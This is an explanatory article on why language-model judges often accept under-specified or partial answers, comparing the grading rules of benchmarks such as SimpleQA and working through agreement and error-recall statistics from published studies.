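# Incomplete answers and automated graders: why model judges misgrade under-specified responses, and which evaluation designs help

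## What an incomplete answer is and how a model grades it

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions in free text. Developers usually check whether the answers are right with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. Each question has a reference, the answer or list of answers that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers now commonly use a second language model, called the judge. The judge receives a question and an answer, often with a reference, and returns a verdict or a score.

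Judges have particular trouble grading answers that are accurate but leave out part of what the question asked for. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with human graders on trivia questions and found the judges better at catching completely wrong answers than partly wrong ones.

An under-specified, or incomplete, answer is either coarser than the question requires or partial. Suppose a question asks on what day the Berlin Wall fell, and the reference answer is "9 November 1989". "November 1989" is true but too coarse, while "10 November 1989" is wrong. If another question asks which three Brontë sisters wrote novels, and the reference is "Charlotte, Emily and Anne", then "Charlotte and Emily" is a partial answer.

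### Why string matching gave way to judges

Older benchmarks compared the text of an answer with one or more reference answers. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference. Containment accepts it if a reference appears anywhere in it. Token F1 scores word overlap from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer.

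Word overlap tracks correctness poorly on the Berlin question. The correct answer "9th November 1989" shares two of its three words with the reference and gets an F1 of 0.67, the same as the wrong answer "10 November 1989". The incomplete answer "November 1989" scores higher than both, at 0.8.

Exact match fails in the other direction, by rejecting paraphrases. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected human ratings of system answers that did not exactly match the reference. The raters considered 55% of those answers equivalent to the reference. Wordy chat models made the problem worse. In the trivia experiment of Thakur and colleagues, the chat version of Meta's open model Llama-2 13B scored 0.25% under exact match and 56.5% with human graders.

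*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found an advantage to the strictness of exact match, which rejected 48 of 115 correct answers but accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Neither exact match nor containment will accept the incomplete answer "November 1989" unless the reference list includes it. A model judge compares meanings, so it can accept correct paraphrases, but it can also accept incomplete answers.

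### What goes into a judge and what comes out

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) write the grading procedure as V = J(P). The judge J receives a prompt P containing the question, the candidate answer and the reference, and returns a verdict V.

The prompt also contains instructions, which vary a good deal. Thakur and colleagues tried four versions, ranging from about 45 tokens (word pieces) to about 300. The shortest tells the judge to review the question, examine the references and output "correct" or "incorrect", and doesn't mention incomplete answers. With that prompt, the judge's standard for completeness has to come from its training. The longest includes a rule that "December" is incorrect when the reference is "December 20".

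A judge can output a single word, as in that experiment, or True or False with a brief explanation, as in Badshah and Sajjad's work. In *Cortex* (2026), it outputs one of three letters, for correct, incorrect and not attempted. Other judges return a number. The prompt in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) calls for written feedback and then a score from 1 to 5. An answer with very minor omissions can get a 4, and one with significant omissions a 2. It is not obvious where "November 1989" belongs on such a scale, because it omits only one number, but the question was about that number.

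Feng and colleagues break the verdict into five fixed-choice fields. The judge records whether the answer commits to one candidate, how that candidate relates to the references, whether a short note of facts from Wikipedia supports it, whether the judge's own knowledge from training supports it, and whether the answer states anything false about what the question asks about. A program then skips the fields that do not apply and computes a score. If the Wikipedia note does not settle the matter, an answer marked "coarser" in the second field scores 0.85 and one marked "partial" scores 0.6, before the program's final adjustments.

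A judge sometimes returns no usable score. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has the judge put its score inside a fixed marker and skips any response in which a program cannot find a score.

The individual verdicts then add up to a benchmark score. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is a much-copied example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how it works. The judge labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Let C be the percentage of all questions with a correct answer, and A the percentage correct among the attempted ones. The headline score is their harmonic mean:

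F = 2CA / (C + A)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 incomplete. If the judge marks the incomplete answers correct, C, A and F are all 70. If it marks them incorrect, F is 60. If it marks them not attempted, C is 60, A is 66.7 (60 out of 90) and F is 63.2. The same set of answers can therefore vary by up to ten points in F, depending on how the judge grades the incomplete ones.

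Verdicts can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a grader assigns a reward to each of a model's answers, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. *CompassVerifier* (2025) offers a single grader for both evaluation and reward. *Libra* (2025), a work on reward models, uses a prompt that tells the grader to treat the reference as authoritative and return only "Correct" or "Wrong" for the final answer. If a grader rewarded "November 1989" as much as the full date, this process would not train the model to include the day.

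### Defining incompleteness by direction of inference

An under-specified answer follows from the reference but doesn't contain enough information to derive it. For example, if the reference is that the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, the answer "November 1989" follows from it, but someone who knows only the month cannot work out the day.

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, turned this idea into a grading procedure. "November 1989" on its own is not a claim and implies nothing, so a language model first combines question and answer into a full statement: "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989." It does the same for the reference. A second step tests whether each statement implies the other. The possible outcomes look like this for the two running examples:

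| Relation to the reference | Reference implies answer | Answer implies reference | Berlin Wall | Brontë sisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | yes | yes | "Nov. 9, 1989" | "Anne, Emily and Charlotte" |
| More specific | no | yes | "the evening of 9 November 1989" | all three, with their pen names |
| Under-specified | yes | no | "November 1989" | "Charlotte and Emily" |
| Wrong | no | no | "10 November 1989" | "Charlotte, Emily and Maria" |

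Yao and Barbosa call an answer incorrect whenever neither the answer nor the reference implies the other. This includes some answers that are merely beside the point, such as "in the evening" for the Berlin question. For studying omissions, it is more useful to call an answer wrong only if it contradicts the reference, meaning that the two cannot both be true.

An incomplete answer can pass a judge because it contradicts nothing in the reference. Suppose the reference is "9 November 1989" and the answer is "November 1989". If the judge checks each claim in the answer against the reference, the month and year match, and the answer passes. To find the missing day, the judge has to check whether each element of the reference appears in the answer. A judge that looks only for contradictions will always accept "November 1989", even though it will reject "10 November 1989". A one-word verdict doesn't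 show which check the judge performed.

Wei and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. Benchmarks differ on how to grade an answer that is consistent with the reference but does not fully contain it. SimpleQA counts it as not attempted, the *Cortex* prompt counts it as incorrect, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) accepts any subset of a list of correct items.

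The inference test doesn't measure how much is missing from an answer. "1989" and "the twentieth century" also follow from the reference, but they are much less useful than the month. Yao and Barbosa try to capture this difference by having a model write out the inference from reference to answer and counting the steps. The test also depends on background knowledge. In their example, a television show is filmed on Oak Island and a system answers "Nova Scotia, Canada", which follows only for someone who knows where Oak Island is.

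Whether a partial answer is under-specified or wrong can depend on how it is rewritten as a statement. Suppose the reference lists Charlotte, Emily and Anne as the Brontë sisters who wrote novels, and the response names only Charlotte and Emily. "Charlotte and Emily Brontë wrote novels" follows from the reference, so the answer is only under-specified. "The Brontë sisters who wrote novels were Charlotte and Emily" reads naturally as a complete list, and on that reading the answer is wrong because it denies that Anne wrote any. Dates are less prone to this problem because readers don't take "in November" to exclude the 9th.

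Finally, the reference may not match what the question asked. If the question were "In which month and year did the Wall fall?" and the reference still gave the full date, "November 1989" would be a complete answer, even though it doesn't imply the full date. Wei and colleagues tried to fix the required precision in advance by having question writers ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". But *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected set of 1,000 of the questions, still found and repaired date references that were too specific or not specific enough. An answer is therefore under-specified only if it follows from the reference without implying it and the question asked for the missing part. Bulian and colleagues include the second condition by requiring that an acceptable answer omit no information *relevant* to the question. For example, "secondary school"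 is acceptable in place of "secondary school teachers" if the question was about types of teacher.

### Answers that look similar but are not incomplete

A refusal ("I don't know the date") makes no claim about the matter that could be true or false. A hedged answer ("probably 9 November 1989, but I would check") gives everything the question asked for but expresses doubt. The SimpleQA grading template, as reproduced in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), permits hedging as long as the response includes the full reference answer and nothing in it contradicts that answer.

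An answer that lists several rival candidates is harder to classify. "9 or 10 November 1989" follows from the reference but does not imply it, so on logic alone it would count as under-specified. It differs from an ordinary under-specified answer because the model has not chosen between the candidates. Feng and colleagues therefore check for commitment first, and their program gives an answer with several candidates a base score of 0.25. In SimpleQA, naming a wrong footballer alongside the right one makes the answer incorrect.

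An answer may also stop short because the model reached a length limit, in which case the missing day is little evidence of what the model knew. The word "incomplete" can mislead here. *CompassVerifier* has a label for "incomplete" responses, which it groups with repetitive ones and refusals, but when a question requires several items, it treats an answer that matches only some of them as incorrect.

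The border between a coarse answer and a refusal is less clear. Haas and colleagues give the example of a question about how many years a television character had worked in his department, for which the reference answer was "7". The model replied that the show gives no precise number but that he had been there a very long time. This could be a vague answer or a polite refusal, and the judge's verdicts varied when they had it grade responses of this kind repeatedly.

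### Measuring a judge's errors

Researchers measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same answers. A lenient error is when the judge accepts an answer that humans labeled incorrect, and a strict error is when it rejects one they labeled correct. For judges that return scores between 0 and 1, Feng and colleagues define lenient error as the mean score on incorrect answers and strict error as the mean shortfall from 1 on correct answers. If every score is 0 or 1, these are the two error rates.

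A judge that accepts an incomplete answer such as "November 1989" makes a lenient error if the human graders' rule is to reject it, and a judge that rejects the answer makes a strict error if their rule is to accept it.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, provides a small table to calculate with. It sets a judge's verdicts on answers from the model GPT-4o against human labels, in percent of all answers:

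| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

Percent agreement is the sum of the two cells where the judge and the human agree, 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. Correct answers made up 72.0% of all answers, and the judge rejected 10.8 of those 72.0 points, a strict error rate of 15%. Incorrect answers made up the other 28.0%, and the judge accepted 0.9 of those 28.0 points, a lenient error rate of about 3%.

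Percent agreement flatters a judge when most answers are correct, because two graders who both say "correct" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Scott's pi corrects for this:

π = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Averaging the two graders' shares for each label, squaring the averages and adding the squares gives pₑ. In the legal table, the judge labels 62.1% of answers "correct" and the humans label 72.0% "correct", an average of 0.6705. The average for "incorrect" is 0.3295. This gives pₑ = 0.6705² + 0.3295² = 0.558, and π = (0.883 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or about 0.74. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

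Thakur and colleagues prefer pi to the better-known Cohen's kappa, which computes chance agreement from each grader's own share of each label. If one grader is systematically stricter than the other, kappa's baseline partly adjusts for that difference, which is part of what one wants to measure.

Percent agreement and pi don't show which answers the judge gets wrong. To find out, Thakur and colleagues sorted a model's incorrect answers by type of error and computed the share of each type that the judge marked incorrect, which can be called error recall. Suppose human graders call 70 of 100 answers correct, 25 wrong and 5 incomplete, and incomplete answers count as incorrect. A judge that accepts all five incomplete answers but grades the rest correctly has 95% agreement and a pi of 0.87. Its error recall is 100% for wrong answers and zero for incomplete ones.

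## What grading rules and human graders do with incomplete answers

The grading rule determines whether a judge is wrong to accept "November 1989", and benchmark makers have written conflicting rules. Some makers count the answer as incorrect, while others put it in a separate class, leave it out of the analysis, or accept it under certain conditions.

### The rules compared

Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to mark "December" incorrect when the reference is "December 20". They asked them to act like a teacher marking an exam and to accept an answer only if it means the same as one of the references. Graders who could not decide marked the answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for later review.

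An answer has to match only one reference, so the reference list also determines how precise the answer must be. For the question about the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, the list includes both "Sunil Gavaskar" and "Gavaskar", so the surname alone passes. If the list for the Berlin question included "November 1989", the month and year would pass too.

SimpleQA's rule is less clear. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, "November 1989" and "Charlotte and Emily" both count as not attempted, but one of the worked examples in the judge's prompt seems to conflict with that definition. The question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the reference is "Malia and Sasha", and the prompt lists "Malia." as incorrect. A longer answer that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child is listed as not attempted.

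A bare "Malia." may count as incorrect because it reads as a complete list, whereas an answer that also expresses uncertainty does not. The prompt doesn't state this reason, so the judge has to infer it from the examples. A model that can give only one of the two names gets the milder label if it says it doesn't know the other.

The prompt has no example of a date that is too coarse. Its general reasons for "not attempted" fit "November 1989", but Wei and colleagues treated similar answers as incorrect when they checked their data. They had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. On review, they found that the judge had wrongly rejected 15 of these and that the other 41 were incorrect. Seven of the 41 were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for the month and year.

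Haas and colleagues revised the prompt for SimpleQA Verified but kept "Malia." among the incorrect examples. They changed the label for answers that list rival candidates without choosing one from "incorrect" to "not attempted". Under the revised rule, "9 or 10 November 1989" and "November 1989" are therefore both "not attempted", while "Charlotte and Emily" is still "incorrect".

*Cortex* grades SimpleQA answers with a much shorter prompt, which lists incomplete answers as incorrect and reserves the not-attempted class for refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim. "November 1989" makes a factual claim, so a judge that follows the prompt should mark it incorrect. The description above the prompt, however, places "insufficiently specific answers" in the not-attempted class. A SimpleQA score from this prompt is not strictly comparable with one from OpenAI's.

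*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also adapts the SimpleQA prompt. It uses the labels "partially" and "other" and excludes answers with those labels from the analysis, which makes a model's accuracy higher than if its incomplete answers counted as incorrect.

*Why Don't You Know?* uses the most permissive rule, which accepts any subset of the correct items. The rule makes sense there because the researchers first reworded the questions to ask for one item. For example, a question asking for the two main factions in the English Civil War became "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," so naming one faction is a complete answer. The rule would not suit the Brontë question, which asks for all three sisters. For questions with a single answer, the researchers used a different prompt, which marks a response incorrect if it does not contain the correct answer.

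Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared models' answers to the same factual question asked alone and as part of a longer query. Their judge's prompt lists "correct vagueness" as a ground for accepting an answer. In one example, the reference answer is that a symmetric shape must divide into "two or more identical pieces", and "two halves" is accepted. But the prompt ends with an exception for questions that require a specific answer, as scientific and historical questions often do. For these, only the most precise answer is correct, and the judge has to decide which questions fall under the exception.

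The table applies these rules to the two running examples. Where a rule has no matching example, the entry follows its general wording.

| Rule | "November 1989" (the day was asked for) | "Charlotte and Emily" (three names were asked for) |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, human guidelines | incorrect | incorrect |
| Wei and colleagues, definitions | not attempted | not attempted |
| Wei and colleagues, judge's prompt | not attempted | incorrect |
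| Haas and colleagues, revised prompt | not attempted | incorrect |
| *Cortex*, judge's prompt | incorrect | incorrect |
| *Why Don't You Know?*, two prompts | incorrect | correct |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, judge's prompt | incorrect | probably incorrect |

Knowing which benchmark produced a score is therefore not enough to know how incomplete answers were graded. A paper's description of a grading rule may also differ from the prompt. For instance, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues name omission as a ground for rejection in their appendix, but the short-answer prompt doesn't list it as one.

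The choice of label matters most when a benchmark penalizes wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a question not attempted and −p for an incorrect answer, with p = 9 as an example. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, 5 wrongly and 5 incompletely. With p = 9, its average score is 0.50 if the incomplete answers count as correct, 0.45 if they count as not attempted and 0 if they count as incorrect.

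### Which omissions count

Even a strict rule needs exceptions, because references often contain details that the question didn't ask for. The SimpleQA prompt has two. First, the answer needs to include only what the question requested. If the question asks in which episode two characters of a television series married, the judge should accept either the episode number or the episode title, even though the reference gives both. Second, the judge should accept answers that omit details the question makes obvious. "San Francisco" is enough for "San Francisco, California", and "Michelle" is enough for the name of Barack Obama's wife.

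Under these exceptions, an incomplete answer can count as correct. Thakur and colleagues illustrate their under-specified category with a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" leaves out the numbers of the last three, and Thakur and colleagues count it as incorrect. A judge applying the SimpleQA exception could reasonably accept it, because the question names the dynasty and only one Tudor monarch had each of those three names.

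Numbers raise a similar problem. The original SimpleQA prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is "120k", then "115k" passes and "113k" fails. The prompt grades "around 100k" as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

Haas and colleagues replaced this general instruction with a range written into each numerical reference answer. They generally require an exact match for counts up to 50 and allow about 1% either way for quantities up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. On the 1,073 questions remaining at that stage, this change raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. The questions were the same, so most of the gain probably came from the looser standard rather than better answers.

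Dates did not get ranges of this kind. A range wouldn't help much with "November 1989" anyway, since that answer omits the day rather than getting it slightly wrong. The benchmark's makers would have to decide whether the question requires the day.

### Older labels for incomplete answers

Evaluators had separate labels for incomplete answers long before they used models as judges. The question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems, had an "inexact" category for responses that gave the right answer but with too much added or part of it missing. SemEval-2013 Task 7, a competition in automatically grading students' answers, used the label "partially correct, incomplete".

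A separate label lets the grader record what is wrong with an answer without deciding how much credit it deserves. Whoever computes the score can decide that later and change it without regrading. The TREC label is less useful for studying omissions because it covers both overlong and incomplete answers.

Bulian and colleagues' test of equivalence allows an answer to omit only irrelevant details, which gives graders a reason to accept a missing "California" but not a missing day. Graders must still judge what is relevant, which is easy when a question asks for "the day" and harder when it asks "when".

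### How far human graders agree

Thakur and colleagues had three people grade each of 1,200 answers. On average, a grader agreed with the majority verdict on 98.5% of answers, with a Scott's pi of 96.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Half the answers came from Llama-2 7B and half from the stronger Llama-3.1 70B, and pi was nearly the same for both.

These figures slightly overstate how often two graders agree with each other, because each grader's own vote helps form the majority. With three graders and two possible verdicts, at most one person can dissent on any answer. Each grader dissented on about 1.5% of answers on average, so the three were split on about 4.4%, or roughly 53 of the 1,200. Agreement is still very high, since two graders picked at random would agree on about 97% of answers.

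The figures do not show how well the graders agreed on incomplete answers. If 120 of the 1,200 answers were incomplete and all 53 splits fell on them, the graders would have disagreed on 44% of the incomplete answers while agreeing almost perfectly overall. This extreme case is unlikely when the guidelines address such answers directly, but overall agreement alone can't rule it out. After finding such high agreement, Thakur and colleagues used only one human grader per answer for the rest of their experiments.

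Other validation figures compare a judge with a single person. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that its judge agreed with a human annotator on 99.3% of answers to questions with several valid answers. The grading rule there removes most of the difficulty because it does not penalize missing items. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report 92.0% agreement for short answers, on a sample of 250, and 94.8% for long ones. Without a second annotator, readers cannot tell whether the roughly 20 disputed short answers were the judge's mistakes or cases on which two people would also have disagreed.

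Wei and colleagues informally checked the SimpleQA judge by reading 100 answers from each of its three classes, and disagreed with it on only two of the 300. They don't report how many of the 300 were incomplete. The not-attempted class contains plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, so agreement could be almost this high even if the judge handled incomplete answers poorly.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares the labels of two model judges rather than those of people. The two judges agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. In most of the about 75 disagreements, one judge chose "partially" or "other" and the second gave a definite verdict.

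### What changed when people checked the facts

Human labels also depend on what graders compare an answer with. EVOUNA, a set of human-graded answers introduced in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), contains responses from five systems to questions from two older benchmarks. Its creators graded each answer themselves by comparing it with the reference answers, and they checked agreement between annotators on 500 answers from each part of the set.

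Feng and colleagues sampled 998 of these answers and relabeled 400 by factual correctness. They chose all 167 answers on which their own grader disagreed with at least one of three judges that saw only the references, plus 233 at random from the rest. To correct for the extra disputed cases, they weighted each randomly chosen answer as about 3.6 answers in their estimates. Two annotators worked independently and looked up the facts themselves, seeing the question and the answer but not the references.

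By their estimate, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are factually wrong.

This can distort the measurement of judges. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are originally labeled correct and 30 incorrect. At the estimated rates, about 3 of the 70 are factually wrong and about 9 of the 30 are factually correct. A perfect fact-checker would agree with only about 88% of the original labels, and the 9 answers it rightly accepted would count as lenient errors.

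The 30% can include fully correct answers as well as incomplete ones, because a correct answer fails to match when the reference list is incomplete or out of date. Wei and colleagues found an example in their own data. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a reference that gave only one year would lead a grader to reject the other. The answer "2015" would not be under-specified, because it gives everything the question asked for.

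Graders who check facts still need a rule about completeness. Feng and colleagues count an answer as correct if it "answers what was asked without a material factual error". As an answer to "On what day did the Berlin Wall fall?", "November 1989" contains no factual error, but it fails the first half of the rule because it leaves out the day.

The two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers, and a third person settled those. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.74, well below the pi that Thakur and colleagues report. The comparison is unfair because the sample contained many answers on which graders had already differed, and because looking up facts is harder than comparing two short strings.

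### When more than one verdict is defensible

Thakur and colleagues used a grading rule that explicitly covered incomplete answers, and their human graders agreed on nearly everything. Under that rule, accepting "December" for "December 20" is a mistake, and their model judges made it often. Human disagreement about incomplete answers is therefore little reason to excuse the judges' verdicts in this study.

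The judges may not have been given the rule. Thakur and colleagues write that they built the judge prompts from the human guidelines, but the template they print for their main evaluation only tells the judge to decide whether the response is correct given the references. If the error analysis used that template, a lenient verdict shows that the judge applied a different standard from the human graders, not that it ignored an instruction. They also tried longer prompts that require complete answers. These changed the strongest judges' overall agreement with humans little, but the comparison doesn't measure agreement on incomplete answers separately.

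The objection is stronger when nobody has stated a rule or the rule contradicts itself. For example, SimpleQA's definition supports grading "Charlotte and Emily" as not attempted, but the example in the prompt supports grading it as incorrect. Research from 2025 on validating judges uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where graders can reasonably defend more than one rating.

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are incomplete and there is no rule for grading them. Three human graders think either verdict is defensible but have to choose one, and two of the three choose "incorrect" each time, so the majority label for all ten is "incorrect". Two model judges grade the other 90 answers perfectly, but one rejects the ten incomplete answers and the other accepts them. The first judge gets 100% agreement with the human labels and the second gets 90%. The difference reflects only how the people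 and judges handled cases that the instructions didn't cover.

Alternatively, human graders can select every verdict they consider defensible, and a judge counts as wrong only if its verdict is not among them. Both judges would then score 100%, but the score would no longer show which judge is more lenient, and leniency still affects the benchmark results. Anyone who wants a single accuracy figure has to choose a rule for the ten answers.

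The wording of the question also limits where the objection applies. If the question is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?", a grader without further instructions could accept "November 1989" or ask for the day. If it is "On what day did the Berlin Wall fall?", accepting the month is much harder to defend because the question specifies a day.

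## How often judges misgrade incomplete answers, measured against human labels

The trivia experiment by Thakur and colleagues gives the most detailed count of judges' mistakes by type. Its human graders marked incomplete answers incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of the incomplete ones. Meta's Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively. Both judges still agreed closely with people overall.

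### Overall agreement

Thakur and colleagues drew 400 questions from TriviaQA, a benchmark built from trivia and quiz-league websites. Nine models answered them: GPT-4 Turbo, plus base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and of three sizes of Llama-2. Base models are trained only to continue text, and chat versions are trained further to follow instructions. Every prompt included five sample questions with short answers. People graded all 3,600 responses.

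Thirteen judges then graded the same responses. Eleven were language models and two were the string-matching rules, exact match and containment. However, Thakur and colleagues call all thirteen "models" in the abstract of the July 2025 workshop version.

Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had the highest Scott's pi, at 0.88, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 0.87. Agreement among the human graders was 0.96. Smaller judges did much worse, with Llama-3 8B at 0.59 and Google's Gemma 2B at 0.26. Containment scored 0.64, higher than three of the eleven models did.

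To test how stable these values were, Thakur and colleagues recomputed pi on five random sets of 300 questions drawn from the same 400. The results for the best judges barely changed. But any two of these sets share at least 200 questions, so the test understates how much pi would vary on new questions.

Pi also doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low. GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine answering models lower than people did, and its scores across all nine averaged 1.2 points below the human scores. Llama-3 70B scored all nine higher than people did, by 2.7 points on average. Thakur and colleagues report in their abstract that even the best judges' scores differ from human scores by up to 5 points, but some gaps in their score table are larger. For example, people scored the chat version of Llama-2 13B at 56.5%, while Llama-3 70B gave it 64.0% and Llama-3.1 70B gave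 it 64.75%.

Another comparison found judges slightly stricter than people overall. Badshah and Sajjad had three models answer 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, including TriviaQA. Three people and three model judges graded the answers, and each group's verdict was decided by majority. The judges' scores were 1 to 7 points lower than the human scores in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and equal in the ninth. These totals don't rule out leniency toward incomplete answers, because the judges may have wrongly rejected an even larger number of correct ones.

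### Error recall by type

To see which mistakes the judges caught, Thakur and colleagues sorted 900 outputs of the base Llama-2 7B model by hand into five categories. The table shows the share of each category that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B marked incorrect. The examples all answer the question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The reference answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I", in any order.

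| Type of error | Example | "Proportion" as printed | GPT-4 Turbo error recall | Llama-3 70B error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect entity | Henry VII, James I, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I | 86.9% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Under-specified | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth | 37.3% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too few entities | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | 2.47% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
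| Too many entities | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I, James I, and Elizabeth I | 2.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other | A reply that the model doesn't know the answer | 1.23% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo accepted about two in three under-specified answers, and Llama-3 70B accepted about three in four. Both judges rejected nearly all answers that named the wrong entity.

The categories don't quite match the distinction between coarser and partial answers. The under-specified example is a coarser answer, since it names all five monarchs but leaves out the numbers for three of them. A partial answer such as "Charlotte and Emily" would presumably belong under "too few entities". But the example in that category also includes James I, who was not a Tudor, so a judge could reject it for the wrong name without noticing that anything was missing. The higher recall in that row is therefore weak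 evidence that judges notice missing items.

The table's only under-specified example is also a mild case, which a judge applying the SimpleQA exceptions could accept. If many answers in the row were like it, the low recall is partly due to a strict human rule. If most were like "December" for "December 20", the judges failed to notice that requested information was missing. One example isn't enough to tell which kind was more common.

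Newer models have replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, which date from 2024. A current judge's error recall could be much higher or lower than 33.9%, so anyone who wants to use one would need to measure it.

### How many answers were under-specified?

The "proportion" column adds up to 130.6%, so its entries cannot be shares of a single set of answers in which each answer has only one label. The figures are the same in an early version of the paper and a later one.

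The recall figures don't fit the possible explanation that some answers received two labels, for example because they named a wrong monarch and also left out a number. The first two rows add up to 124.2%, so at least 24.2% of the answers would have to be both under-specified and wrong about an entity. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 1.7% of the wrong-entity answers, or about 1.5% of all answers, so the double-labelled answers it rejected would make up at least 22.7% of the total. Those rejections alone would give it an error recall of at least 61% on under-specified answers, well above the reported 33.9%.

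A more likely explanation is an error in the under-specified entry. The other four proportions all fit a total of 405 incorrect answers, with 352 giving a wrong entity, 10 too few, 11 too many and 5 in the "other" category. Nearly all the recall figures in those rows also work out to whole numbers of answers. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's 98.3% would be 346 out of 352. This leaves 27 under-specified answers, or 6.7% of the total. That count still doesn't fit the 33.9% figure, since 9 out of 27 is 33.3% and 10 out of 27 is 37.0%.

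The exact number of under-specified answers matters more for comparing the two judges than for the main finding. If there were only 27, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo's recall would be about 19% to 52%. If there were 151 (37.3% of 405), it would be about 27% to 42%. Both ranges are far below 98.3%, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap between under-specified and wrong answers. But with 27 answers, the two judges would differ by only about three, too few to conclude that GPT-4 Turbo has better recall on under-specified answers.

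Labeling mistakes are another source of uncertainty. Thakur and colleagues list five hours of human time for the error analysis, or about 20 seconds for each of the 900 outputs. That may be enough for a short trivia answer, but it would be easy to mislabel borderline cases between "under-specified" and "correct" at that speed.

### A model of leniency, and what it misses

Thakur and colleagues also estimated each judge's general tendency to say "correct". In their model, a judge gives the same verdict as the human with probability P_c. Otherwise it ignores the answer and flips a weighted coin, which comes up "correct" with probability P₊. The two probabilities determine how the judge treats correct and incorrect answers:

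share of correct answers accepted = P_c + (1 − P_c) P₊

share of incorrect answers rejected = P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊)

The researchers measured the two shares on the left of the equations and solved for the probabilities. Adding the equations shows that P_c equals the sum of the two shares minus 1. P₊ is then the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepted, divided by 1 − P_c.

For GPT-4 Turbo, P_c is 0.87 and P₊ is 0.69. It therefore accepted 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.69, or about 96%, of correct answers and rejected 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.31, or about 91%, of incorrect ones. The next table shows the same rates for four other judges, along with the average score each gave the nine answering models. Human graders gave an average of 69.8.

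| Judge | Pi | P_c | P₊ | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected | Average score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 98% | 90% | 71.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% | 72.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97% | 77% | 74.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | almost 100% | 66% | 79.4 |

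All five judges were better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting incorrect ones. The difference was small for GPT-4 Turbo and very large for Llama-2 70B, which accepted about a third of all incorrect answers.

The weak point of the model is the coin, because it treats every incorrect answer alike. If GPT-4 Turbo really behaved this way, it would reject about 91% of wrong-entity answers and also about 91% of under-specified ones. The error table gives 98.3% and 33.9%. The overall figure conceals the difference because under-specified answers are fairly rare. If incorrect answers were all of these two types, an overall rate of 91% would result if about one in nine were under-specified. (The match is only rough, since the 91% covers all nine answering models and the error table covers one.)

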